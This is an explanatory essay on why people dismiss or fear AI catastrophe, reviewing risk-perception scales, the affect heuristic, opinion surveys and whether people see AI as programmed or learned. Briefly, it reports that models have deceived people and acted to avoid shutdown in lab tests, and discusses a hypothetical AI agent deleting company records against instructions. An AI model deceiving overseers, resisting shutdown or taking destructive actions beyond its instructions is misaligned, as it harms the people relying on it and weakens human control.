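The control scale, however, does not capture disagreement about whether engineers and governments can control AI. It measures whether the person exposed can avoid death through skill or diligence, so it suits risks such as skiing and power mowers. People who dismiss the risk because "we can always turn it off" could agree that an ordinary person would be helpless in an AI catastrophe and still be confident that engineers and governments would prevent one.

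### Averages, individuals and lists

The most persistent criticism of the psychometric method is that its best results concern averages across people. Fox-Glassman and Weber, citing a 1997 paper by Marris, Langford and colleagues, acknowledge that averaging discards the differences between people and probably makes each person's judgements look more consistent than they are. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that dread and unknown risk explain little of why one person sees more risk than another.

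An invented example shows the arithmetic behind the criticism. Suppose that dread fully determines a hazard's average risk rating, and that each rater departs from that average for personal reasons. If the hazards' averages have a variance of 1 and the personal departures a variance of 4, dread explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in the individual ratings. But if 75 people rate every hazard, and their departures are independent, averaging shrinks the variance from personal departures to 4/75. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4/75), or about 95%, of the variation in the averages, even though the individual ratings are the same.

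Real data show a similar contrast between averages and individuals. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), the largest study of averages, collected ratings of 1,004 possible risks from several thousand people. The nine classic scales predicted 82% of the variation in the hazards' average perceived riskiness, even for hazards that the researchers had held back from the model. Carbone's study of Italian workers analysed individual answers, and the correlation between dread and perceived risk ranged from 0.26 for social media to 0.47 for generative AI. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounted for between 7% and 22% of the differences in perceived risk among people judging the same hazard.

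Fischhoff and colleagues set out to explain why the public fears nuclear power more than swimming, and averages suit that question about hazards. Averages are less help in explaining why one person is alarmed about AI and another is not, because both are judging the same hazard and averaging removes the differences between their judgments.

Researchers have responded by sorting people as well as hazards. Carbone and colleagues divided the workers in their study into four groups, from "under-concerned optimists" to the "anxious and uncertain", though the groups overlap heavily. All four found generative AI unfamiliar, including the group with the most self-reported expertise in cybersecurity. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes four classes of Americans, based on survey data from 2024. The "Extreme Alarm" class, which had the greatest concern and distrust, also rated all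 six driving hazards in the survey as more serious than any other class did, and reported more road rage. The class least concerned about AI rated driving problems as least severe.

This suggests that part of the alarm about AI comes from a person's general tendency to worry, whatever the topic. The YouGov respondents who were concerned about every possible cause of extinction fit this pattern. A correlation can't show how large that part is, and people who are generally wary of technology or of their fellow citizens may have reasons to be.

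The results may also depend on the choice of hazards, because factor analysis can find only the dimensions on which the listed hazards differ. Hussain and colleagues found that two components still covered almost 80% of the variation across their 1,004 risks. But the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Some scales that should have belonged to unknown risk, including newness, correlated at least as strongly with the first component as with the second.

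*Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine scales to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together for all four, but for two of them, control and voluntariness formed a third factor.

People also seem to rate a hazard relative to the others on the list. Carbone's workers gave phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, an average dread rating of 4.3. The 2013 American sample gave cars 3.6, although cars kill people and phishing almost never does. The workers were comparing phishing with browsing the web, while the Americans were comparing cars with handguns and nuclear power. The evidence is rough because the samples and one of the scales also differ, but it is reason enough not to conclude from generative AI's 4.4 and nuclear power's 5.6 that Italians find generative AI nearly as dreadful as nuclear power.

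The original list, however, has given stable results. The hazards' rankings by perceived risk in 1978 and 2013 had a correlation of 0.83, despite 35 years of new technology and a very different group of raters. The core of the dread dimension (catastrophe, gut fear and fatality) has also persisted through every change of list described here. Unknown risk is the less stable dimension, which is a problem because AI stands out most on it.

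### Why this position need not produce alarm

Slovic reported in 1987 that the higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. By that rule, a catastrophic, uncontrollable and poorly understood danger should alarm nearly everyone, so dismissing AI catastrophe is the reaction that needs further explanation.

Unknown risk complicates this. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted an equation for perceived risk across their 30 hazards:

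perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.4 × D − 4.5 × U

Dread raised perceived risk, but unfamiliarity lowered it by about as much, so the equation predicts average perceived risk for a hazard that scores equally high on both. Unfamiliarity had this effect partly because the unfamiliar hazards on the list were mostly mild, such as food colouring and contraceptives. Fatality had a loading of −0.70 on the unknown factor. None of the 30 hazards was both very unfamiliar and very deadly, so the equation can't be trusted for AI catastrophe, which would be both. But the result does undercut the assumption that people fear whatever they don't understand. Someone with no idea how AI could kill anyone may have nothing in mind to fear.

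A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults found a similar pattern. Each person judged some of a set of 15 global risks. On average, respondents rated harm from the two newest technologies on the list, AI and synthetic biology, as the least likely, at 45% each. Natural disasters were rated most likely at 69%, followed by cyber attacks at 68%. AI also ranked second from bottom for expected impact, just above a failure to address climate change.

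That ranking is now out of date. Most Americans had never used a chatbot in 2018. Even Hussain and colleagues, whose 1,004 ratings include one for artificial intelligence, finished collecting them in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. By 2023 AI was in the middle of YouGov's list of extinction threats, and the polls of September 2026 found most Americans concerned about it. The questions differ too much to measure the rise, but AI has plainly moved up from the bottom. People seem to have become more worried about AI as they got to know it, which did not happen as nuclear power became more familiar.

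The nine scales also leave out how likely a hazard is and how soon it might happen, the judgement that dismissal most often depends on. They cover only how bad the hazard is, how strange it is and how helpless people are before it. This hardly mattered for the original hazards, because cars, handguns and reactors exist and everyone knows that accidents occur. But people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe could happen at all. Someone could accept every invented rating in the table above, agree that the outcome would be as dreadful as any on the map, and still dismiss it as people dismiss an asteroid strike. Others may dismiss it because they find AI useful in their work.

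## Perceived benefit, experience of AI, and knowledge

Psychologists have found that people who rate a technology's benefits highly tend to think its risks are small. But someone who saves two hours a day with a chatbot has learned a lot about its usefulness and hardly anything about whether a far more capable system could kill people. The abilities that make AI useful might even make it dangerous, since a system that can design a cure could probably help design a pathogen.

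### One feeling behind two judgements

Fischhoff and colleagues noticed this pattern in their 1978 ratings. It is odd because actual risk and benefit should be positively correlated, if they are correlated at all. Governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain are mostly useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) makes this point and contrasts it with people's ratings of smoking as very risky and not very beneficial, and of vaccines as very beneficial and not very risky.

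Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, linked the pattern to a person's overall opinion of a technology. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. A later explanation, called the affect heuristic, is that people judge both risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling because this is much quicker than weighing evidence.

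The 1994 results also fitted a more deliberate process, in which people asked about risk subtract the benefits and report what is left. To limit such deliberation, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate 23 hazards for risk and benefit, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per answer. For each hazard, they checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The correlation averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among those with no time limit.

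In a second experiment, a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They were then randomly assigned to read short texts, one on each technology, arguing that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant, but included nothing about benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and also raised their average rating of the benefits of nuclear power from 5.25 to 6.02.

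Individual students' ratings were less predictable than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, did not change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating of whichever attribute, risk or benefit, the text did not discuss.

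| What the text argued | Change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The last row does not fit the pattern, because people who read that a technology had little use rated its benefits lower but did not think it more dangerous. If AI works the same way, which neither experiment tested, then news of AI curing diseases would make AI seem safer, and warnings about AI would make it seem less useful, but articles calling AI overhyped would not make it seem more dangerous. That would fit the people in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey who dismissed the risk of extinction because they thought AI was not capable of much.

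Neither experiment measured how people felt about the technologies, so the evidence that one judgement affects the other is stronger than the evidence that feelings cause this effect. Efendic and colleagues suggest that some people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Others may reason that the two are linked, for instance by assuming that an industry with inspectors at every plant must be beneficial enough to justify the inspections.

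### How the German public and AI researchers weigh AI

Brauner and colleagues' survey, which showed 1,100 Germans statements about AI's future, found the same link for AI. Germans who rated AI developments as riskier on average also rated them as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany, and found a weaker correlation of −0.30. The researchers had a median of five years' experience with AI. The team recruited them through its own contacts and by writing to people who had recently published papers.

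Each participant rated 15 randomly drawn statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad if it happened. The team converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
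| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

To see how people combined risk and benefit into an overall verdict, Brauner and colleagues fitted one equation to each group:

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

researchers: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the researchers gave it a little under a third, so the paper concludes that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. But the equations also have different constants, which can offset the difference in weights. If a member of the public and a researcher both rate a development at 40 for benefit and 60 for risk, the public equation gives −3.6 − 21.7 + 28.1 and the researchers' equation gives −10.1 − 11.7 + 24.9, both about +3. If the risk rises to 90, the public's verdict falls to −8.0 and the researchers'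 to −2.7, which is still a small gap on a 200-point scale.

The weights therefore can't explain why the public was so much more negative overall. Putting the public's average ratings into the researchers' equation gives about −20, almost exactly the public's actual overall rating. The two groups mostly disagreed about how risky and how useful AI would be. When Brauner and colleagues compared statements instead of people, both groups also gave risk nearly the same weight (0.50 for the public and 0.48 for the researchers), which is another reason to doubt that experts weigh risk against benefit differently from the public.

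Two of the 71 statements come close to describing an AI catastrophe. The public rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" within ten years at −20, and the researchers rated it at −76. The public leaned towards expecting that humans can no longer control AI (+18), while the researchers leaned against expecting it (−24). Only about 25 researchers rated each statement, so their figures are rough, but the gap on humanity's destruction is among the largest in the survey.

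The risk ratings for these statements are strange because both groups rated the destruction of humanity as a lower personal risk than some everyday uses of AI. The public gave AI that destroys humanity a personal risk rating of 42, and AI that decides on hiring and firing 58. The researchers gave 31 to the destruction of humanity and 70 to AI that writes the news. Participants may have marked down the risk of things they did not expect to happen, or they may have answered from a quick general impression. Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick emotional reactions more than careful weighing. The survey is therefore a fair test of first impressions of AI, but its equations can't show how anyone would weigh a real chance of extinction against a cure for cancer.

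*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports a PsyPost interview in which Brauner said that pointing to concrete benefits might do more for public acceptance of AI than trying to reduce its risks. He called this finding controversial, given how real some of the dangers are. If people use the affect heuristic to judge AI, the finding is also uncomfortable, because a campaign about benefits could lower their estimate of the danger without telling them anything about it.

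### Whether using AI reassures people

Germans who reported understanding AI better and feeling more able to use it rated it as somewhat less risky (a correlation of −0.18) and more useful (0.27). Age, gender, comfort with technology and readiness for AI together accounted for only about 6% of the differences between people in perceived risk.

American data from the spring of 2023 are evidence against the idea that using chatbots calms people down. In its second poll that April, YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

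Age could account for much of this gap. In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and young people were probably much more likely to be using AI tools in early 2023. For example, if 80 of 100 younger adults and 20 of 100 older ones used AI, and using it changed nobody's view, then at those rates of concern 54% of users and 36% of non-users would be concerned. Age alone would then produce a gap of 18 points, compared with the 26 that YouGov found.

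The differences between users and non-users also resembled those between young and old people. Users and non-users were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), as were the young and the old. People who never used AI were less concerned about some other causes of extinction, as were older people. Age is therefore a better explanation for the differences than anything users learned from the tools. Using the tools may still have made some people more worried, which would have been understandable in the months after ChatGPT first startled the public.

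No pollster appears to have published a comparable breakdown for 2026, when far more people use AI, so it is unclear whether the 2023 pattern has lasted. The closest recent evidence concerns jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of people who use Claude, the company's AI model. Those who said that AI had sped up their work the most were also more concerned about AI displacing workers. This is the opposite of what the affect heuristic predicts, perhaps because the same experience is evidence of both benefit and risk. A translator who now finishes a day's work in an hour can see both how useful the tool is and why a client might stop paying for a translator.

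Ordinary use of AI doesn't show people whether a future system would escape human control, so experience may not change their view of catastrophe. The survey can't settle this because it covered only people who had already chosen to use Claude. In another survey of Claude users, covered in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, Anthropic found that expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" regardless of experience.

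Many people also combine high hopes with serious fears. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, including people who did not use AI. Forty-eight per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that it would cost people their jobs. These percentages add up to 112, so at least 12% of respondents held both views. A single good or bad feeling about AI is unlikely to produce that combination. People may rely less on an overall feeling when they answer questions about specific hopes and fears one at a time than when they quickly rate "risk".

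### Whether knowledge reassures people

The survey that most directly tests whether people fear AI because they don't understand it is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It found the reverse, but its measure of understanding is open to dispute. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

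Bryson Gillette, a polling and communications firm, gave respondents a list of things AI might do and asked whether it could already do each one and, if not, when it would, if ever. The firm classed the 24% who got 12 to 16 answers right as having high knowledge and the 15% who got seven or fewer right as having low knowledge. It also described "superhuman AI", systems that far exceed the best people at nearly every mental task, and asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. Seventy-nine per cent of high scorers said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, as did 65% of the middle group and 48% of low scorers.

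Some of this result comes from how the test was marked. The answer key says that AI can already deceive people and take actions to avoid being shut down, and these were among the questions that people most often got wrong. The answers are defensible, since models have done both in laboratory tests, but a sceptic could object that researchers set up those situations on purpose. People who believe both claims will also tend to find extinction plausible, so on these questions alarmed respondents were more likely to be credited with knowledge. A respondent with ten other correct answers lands in the middle group if she doubts both claims, but scores 12 and counts as highly knowledgeable if she accepts them. It would be fairer to leave out both questions and check whether the gap between high and low scorers remains.

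Low scorers were also less likely to call anything a good reason. For example, 91% of high scorers said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. But for superhuman AI, the two groups differed by 16 to 31 points on the risks and by at most 17 points on the benefits. Low scorers' general reluctance to commit therefore explains part of the difference in concern but probably not all of it. High scorers were also older, richer and much more likely to have a degree (53% had been to college, compared with 22% of low scorers). Any of these differences could affect how people answer questions about extinction.

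The institute's interest in the outcome deserves some suspicion, but it can't by itself explain why the groups differed, because everyone read the same descriptions, which gave the case for and against development. The descriptions also included the claim that many AI researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have raised concern in every group. The question was also awkwardly worded. About 23% of respondents said that extinction was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Few of them can have meant that extinction would be acceptable. Some presumably thought it would never happen, and others may have been confused by the negatives.

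People who called themselves knowledgeable held very different views from those who scored well. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 52% among people working in AI and machine learning, and 39% among both daily users of AI tools and low scorers. High scorers mostly said they had basic or working knowledge, and they used AI about as much as everyone else.

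So a poll may link knowledge of AI to enthusiasm if it asks people to rate their own knowledge, and to worry if it tests them. Self-described experts were more often young men, and many people who work in AI depend on it for their salary and professional pride. Their support for unrestricted development may owe more to liking AI than to understanding it. That support was also less firm than it sounds. Among people working in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported "heavily regulated development", the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

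### What experts know, and what correlation can show

The same puzzle appears among AI experts. Field asked 111 of them how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

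Field concludes that some scepticism about catastrophe may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would be important, because reading the research could then reduce the scepticism. But the correlation behind this conclusion is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

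It is also unclear whether knowledge leads to concern or concern leads to knowledge. An expert might learn about instrumental convergence and become worried, or become worried first and then read up on it. Something else could also cause both. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had come through the same Cambridge fellowship programme. They know the vocabulary because it is their job, and many people choose that job because they are already concerned. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics. Ten people with extreme answers to both questions can create a modest correlation in a sample of 111, even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else.

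An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings: a passage on controlling AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention any threat to humanity. Experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the news article did.

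This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity keeps experts calm. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, which is too few to detect a modest effect. A few minutes with an essay is also a poor substitute for months of studying the research. A better test would be to offer a course on AI safety to a few hundred machine-learning researchers, randomly choose who takes it first, and survey everyone before the others start. Researchers could test the effect of using AI in the same way. They could give AI tools to people who have never tried them, randomly choose who gets them now and who gets them in six months, and ask both groups about extinction risk before the second group starts.

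Two people can also agree about today's AI and still differ about how it will develop. Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a retired bus driver agree on what AI can do now, but the engineer expects it to find a cure for Alzheimer's within five years and the driver expects it to stay roughly as it is. They could get the same score on a quiz about current abilities, like the one Bryson Gillette used. The driver has little reason to fear a catastrophe from AI, but the engineer isn't necessarily alarmed either, since most people would welcome a cure. Comparing the two wouldn't show whether working at the company had raised the engineer's expectations, because someone who expected little from AI might never have applied for the job.

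## Whether people think AI is programmed or learned

The engineer and the bus driver disagree about how capable AI will become. People can also disagree about where an AI system's behaviour comes from, which may affect how dangerous it seems to them. Some hold the programmed model, believing that the system does only what people wrote into it. Others hold the learned model, believing that its behaviour comes from training on data and that nobody wrote it line by line. Both are mental models, or working pictures of how something functions that people use to predict what it will do.

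### Written rules and trained numbers

Banks had chatbots long before ChatGPT, and many of them followed rules written by programmers. For example, if a message contained "lost" and "card", the chatbot would show the page for blocking a card. Anyone who could read the program could work out how it would respond to a message, and an engineer could find and fix the line that caused a wrong response. But a customer who typed "someone took my wallet" would get no help, because nobody had written a rule about wallets.

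The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals do not choose their words by rules of this kind. A language model is an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and calculates a score for every word that could come next (strictly, for every word or piece of a word). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the words

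The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the formula on real text, compares its probabilities with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", only three words are possible, and the next word is "sofa". The simplest adjustment raises the score of "sofa" by 1 minus the probability the formula gave it, and lowers each other word's score by the probability the formula gave that word.

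| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.00 | 67% | 1.33 | 36% |
| sofa | 1.00 | 24% | 1.76 | 55% |
| moon | 0.00 | 9% | −0.09 | 9% |

Real training takes much smaller steps, changes the weights that produce the scores instead of the scores themselves, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody decides that "sofa" should have a probability of 55%.

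Companies then train the model further on feedback. People write model answers or rate the ones the system produces, and software checks answers that have a definite solution, such as sums. The same kind of adjustment makes well-rated answers more likely. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, the reason is usually that training has made refusals very probable after such requests. Engineers can measure how often it refuses, but they can't open a file and find a rule that tells it to.

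People still write much of what surrounds an AI model. They write the program that trains it, choose the training text, and prepare the instructions for the people who rate its answers. They also write the website, the filters that block certain requests, and the permissions that decide which files or tools the model can use. Most chatbots also have a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company places before each conversation. The computer doesn't execute these instructions as it would a program. Training makes the model likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it. Permissions are closer to conventional programmed rules, since a model without access to a database can't delete it, however it was trained, unless it finds a way around the restriction.

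The idea that AI is programmed fits the software around a chatbot fairly well, but the idea that AI is learned better describes how the chatbot produces its words.

### Scripts, databases and patterns

The best figures on what Americans believe come from a survey of 2,301 adults in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research. Each question was multiple-choice. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, analyses the published data.

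| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a person in the background writes | 6% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
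| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

The most popular answer to the question about how AI responds was the database, which doesn't fit neatly into either the programmed or the learned model. Since 39% knew that AI learned from text but only 28% said that it guesses words, at least 11% must combine training on text with some other idea of how it answers. Perhaps they think AI reads a large collection of text and then retrieves the right passage. In all, 72% chose an answer in which the words already exist somewhere or a person is writing them. A chatbot like that could have outdated or poor information, but it's hard to see how it could do anything that surprised its makers.

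Respondents who chose the database were partly right. Many chatbots can search the web before they reply, and anyone who has seen one link to a news site has reason to think it looks things up. The "correct" answer is also incomplete, because feedback training changes which words a model favours, so the model does more than imitate the text it learned from.

Using AI didn't seem to teach people how it works. Among regular users, 27% chose the word-guessing answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Age made more difference. Older people tended to say that programmers wrote the rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to know about training on text. That matches the age gap in YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which younger adults were more concerned about extinction from AI. But the surveys are more than two years apart, and young and old people differ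 in many other ways. A stronger test would compare each respondent's answers on how AI works with their answers on its dangers, which the blog post doesn't do.

People describe AI more loosely in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and analysed 11,790 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool, a brain and a search engine, at about 10% each.

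About one in six answers compared AI to a tool or a computer, and one in seven to a search engine or a library. About one in fourteen compared it to a child, an animal or a growing thing such as a plant, which are the metaphors closest to the view that AI is learned. One person said that AI works like teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it, which is a reasonable description of training on feedback.

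Over the period, people compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to children. This could be a shift towards seeing AI as learned rather than programmed, but comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants also became more common, and these describe how AI treats its users rather than how it works. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%.

Cheng and colleagues measured trust in AI but didn't ask about catastrophe. People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the differences in trust. The choice of metaphor accounted for another 3%, and how warm, competent and human the metaphor sounded accounted for a further 6%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more than others did. Apparently, people can think of AI as immensely powerful without fearing it, at least when the power sounds benevolent.

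Interviews show the reasoning behind such answers. For the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues interviewed 25 Americans for two hours each (*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, 2021). The participants talked about information that people "fed" into AI and that AI then "spits out", but had little idea of what happened in between. They thought accurate information would give accurate results. When things went wrong, they blamed glitches, which they saw as exceptions in a basically sound system.

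They blamed serious harm on "bad actors" who misused the technology, and compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers. This view resembles the programmed model in treating the outcome as depending only on what people do with the machine. It may also help explain why more Americans chose human misuse than autonomous AI when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more.

Some of the same ideas about AI led participants to a very different conclusion. Conklin and colleagues found that people assumed AI was always improving and reasoned that robots would eventually surpass human abilities. FrameWorks holds that everyone has several mental models, some of them conflicting, and that the situation determines which one they use. Someone might think of a hammer when her doctor uses AI to read a scan, and of *The Terminator* when a pollster asks about the end of humanity. If so, asking whether a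 person holds the programmed or the learned model is too simple, because the answer depends on the situation.

Experts and the public don't necessarily talk about AI very differently. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both groups explained AI largely by how it resembled or differed from humans, and both saw it as something that people make and use, though they expressed these beliefs slightly differently. Twenty of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and none was 60 or older, so they were better educated and younger than Americans in general. The interviewers didn't ask directly how AI produces its answers. People make both programs and trained models, so we can't tell from the interviews which of the two the participants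 had in mind.

### From "programmed" to "no threat"

The programmed model can lead to dismissal in a few steps:

1. An AI system does only what people wrote into it.
2. The people who write it don't want a catastrophe, so they won't write one in.
3. If something does go wrong, they can find the faulty instruction and change it, or switch the system off.
4. So AI is no threat to humanity.

About 9% of those who rejected the extinction warning in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gave reasons like these. But even ordinary software doesn't always do what its programmers want, because they often write instructions whose consequences they didn't foresee. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on rules that people had written, but its programmers couldn't predict which moves it would choose.

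The learned model leads more naturally to alarm:

1. An AI system's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose and hardly anyone can interpret.
2. Testing shows how the system behaves in the situations that people tried, and it may behave differently in others.
3. If it does something harmful, engineers can train it again, but they can't be certain of having removed the cause.
4. So a sufficiently capable system might do something catastrophic that nobody intended.

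The last step of this argument is weak because unpredictability alone isn't dangerous. A film recommendation can be surprising without hurting anyone. Losing control of an AI would also require the abilities and access that Bengio and colleagues list. And training doesn't always make a system unpredictable. If a bank fits two numbers to its past loans, one for income and one for debt, it has trained a model, but a clerk with a calculator could predict every decision the model makes. Today's language models are hard to predict because of their size and complexity as well as their training.

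People who follow these two chains of reasoning can draw opposite lessons from the same news. A reader with the programmed model who sees the headline "AI agent deletes company's records after being told to change nothing" will look for the person responsible, such as a programmer who made a mistake, an employee who worded the instruction badly, or a saboteur. In her view, the company can correct the error, and the story has no more to do with human extinction than a faulty cash machine does. She may even find it reassuring, because people can fix a mistake once they have discovered it.

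A reader who thinks AI is learned sees the instruction as only one influence on what the system did. Training had made the system likely to follow instructions but also likely to finish its tasks, and this time the second tendency was stronger. He doesn't expect the company to find a faulty line of code. If the system obeys such an instruction 999 times in 1,000, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day should expect about ten failures a day. More training might reduce that to one. The headline worries him mainly because of what a more capable system with wider access could do in a single failure.

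The headline might confuse readers who think AI looks things up in a database, because a tool that only looks things up can't delete anything. They could conclude that the journalist had exaggerated or that a hacker was behind it.

Neither reader could settle the matter from the headline. The company may have given the agent unnecessary permission to delete records, which is a failure in the part of the system that people write. If so, the first reader is right that there is a definite mistake to correct, and the second is right that the instruction wasn't a reliable safeguard.

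### How each picture can support the opposite conclusion

Both chains of reasoning depend on assumptions that a person may not share, and changing one assumption can reverse the conclusion.

| Picture of AI | Why it might calm someone | Why it might alarm someone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | Decent people wrote the rules and can rewrite them | Reckless or hostile people wrote the rules |
| Looked up | It can only repeat what people already know | It gives dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks |
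| Learned | It is only statistics about old text | Nobody chose its behaviour or can fully predict it |

People who believe that every AI system does exactly what its programmers wrote have good reason to be frightened if they think those programmers work for a company that would do anything for money, or on weapons for a hostile government. Their alarm depends on how much they trust the people in charge, so telling them that humans remain in control would make it worse. Learning that AI is trained might calm them a little, if it persuaded them that its owners couldn't order it to do whatever they liked.

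Thinking of AI as learned can also make it seem weak. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues described AI as "a computer predicting the next word" that has "no understanding". This is close to the answer that the Searchlight survey counted as correct, but it easily leads people to think that a system that guesses words could never carry out a plan. That conclusion doesn't follow from how the system produces its output, and systems trained partly by predicting words can now write working software and prove theorems. A sceptic could accept this and still object that writing a proof is a long way from overpowering humanity.

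Other metaphors in the study are just as flexible. People compared AI to a child or a pet because it learns, and most children and dogs learn to behave well. One participant preferred to compare it to a tame wolf, which is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". All three learn their behaviour rather than having it written for them, but they differ in how much harm they could do and how far people trust their training.

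Knowing whether a person thinks AI is programmed or learned is therefore not enough to predict whether they will be alarmed. The belief probably has more influence on what they fear and what they want done about it. Someone who thinks AI is programmed would want to punish bad programmers and restrict who can use the technology, while someone who thinks it is learned would have more reason to want testing or limits on how capable the systems become.

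### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

Surveys and interviews can't show whether changing someone's picture of AI changes their fear of it. The most careful experiments on related questions are in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). They varied whether an AI system was autonomous (able to govern itself) and whether it was sentient (able to sense and feel). Across four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

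In the first experiment, a randomly chosen half of 254 people read a story in which Corion acted independently and could turn itself on at any time. In this version, it noticed a cool breeze one day and stopped its calculations to read about wind. The other half read that Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. In both versions, Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful they thought robots and AI in general might be, for example to future generations, and how much they supported bans on some advanced kinds of AI.

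People who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful than the other group did, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. Support for bans was also slightly higher in that group (*d* = 0.12), but chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

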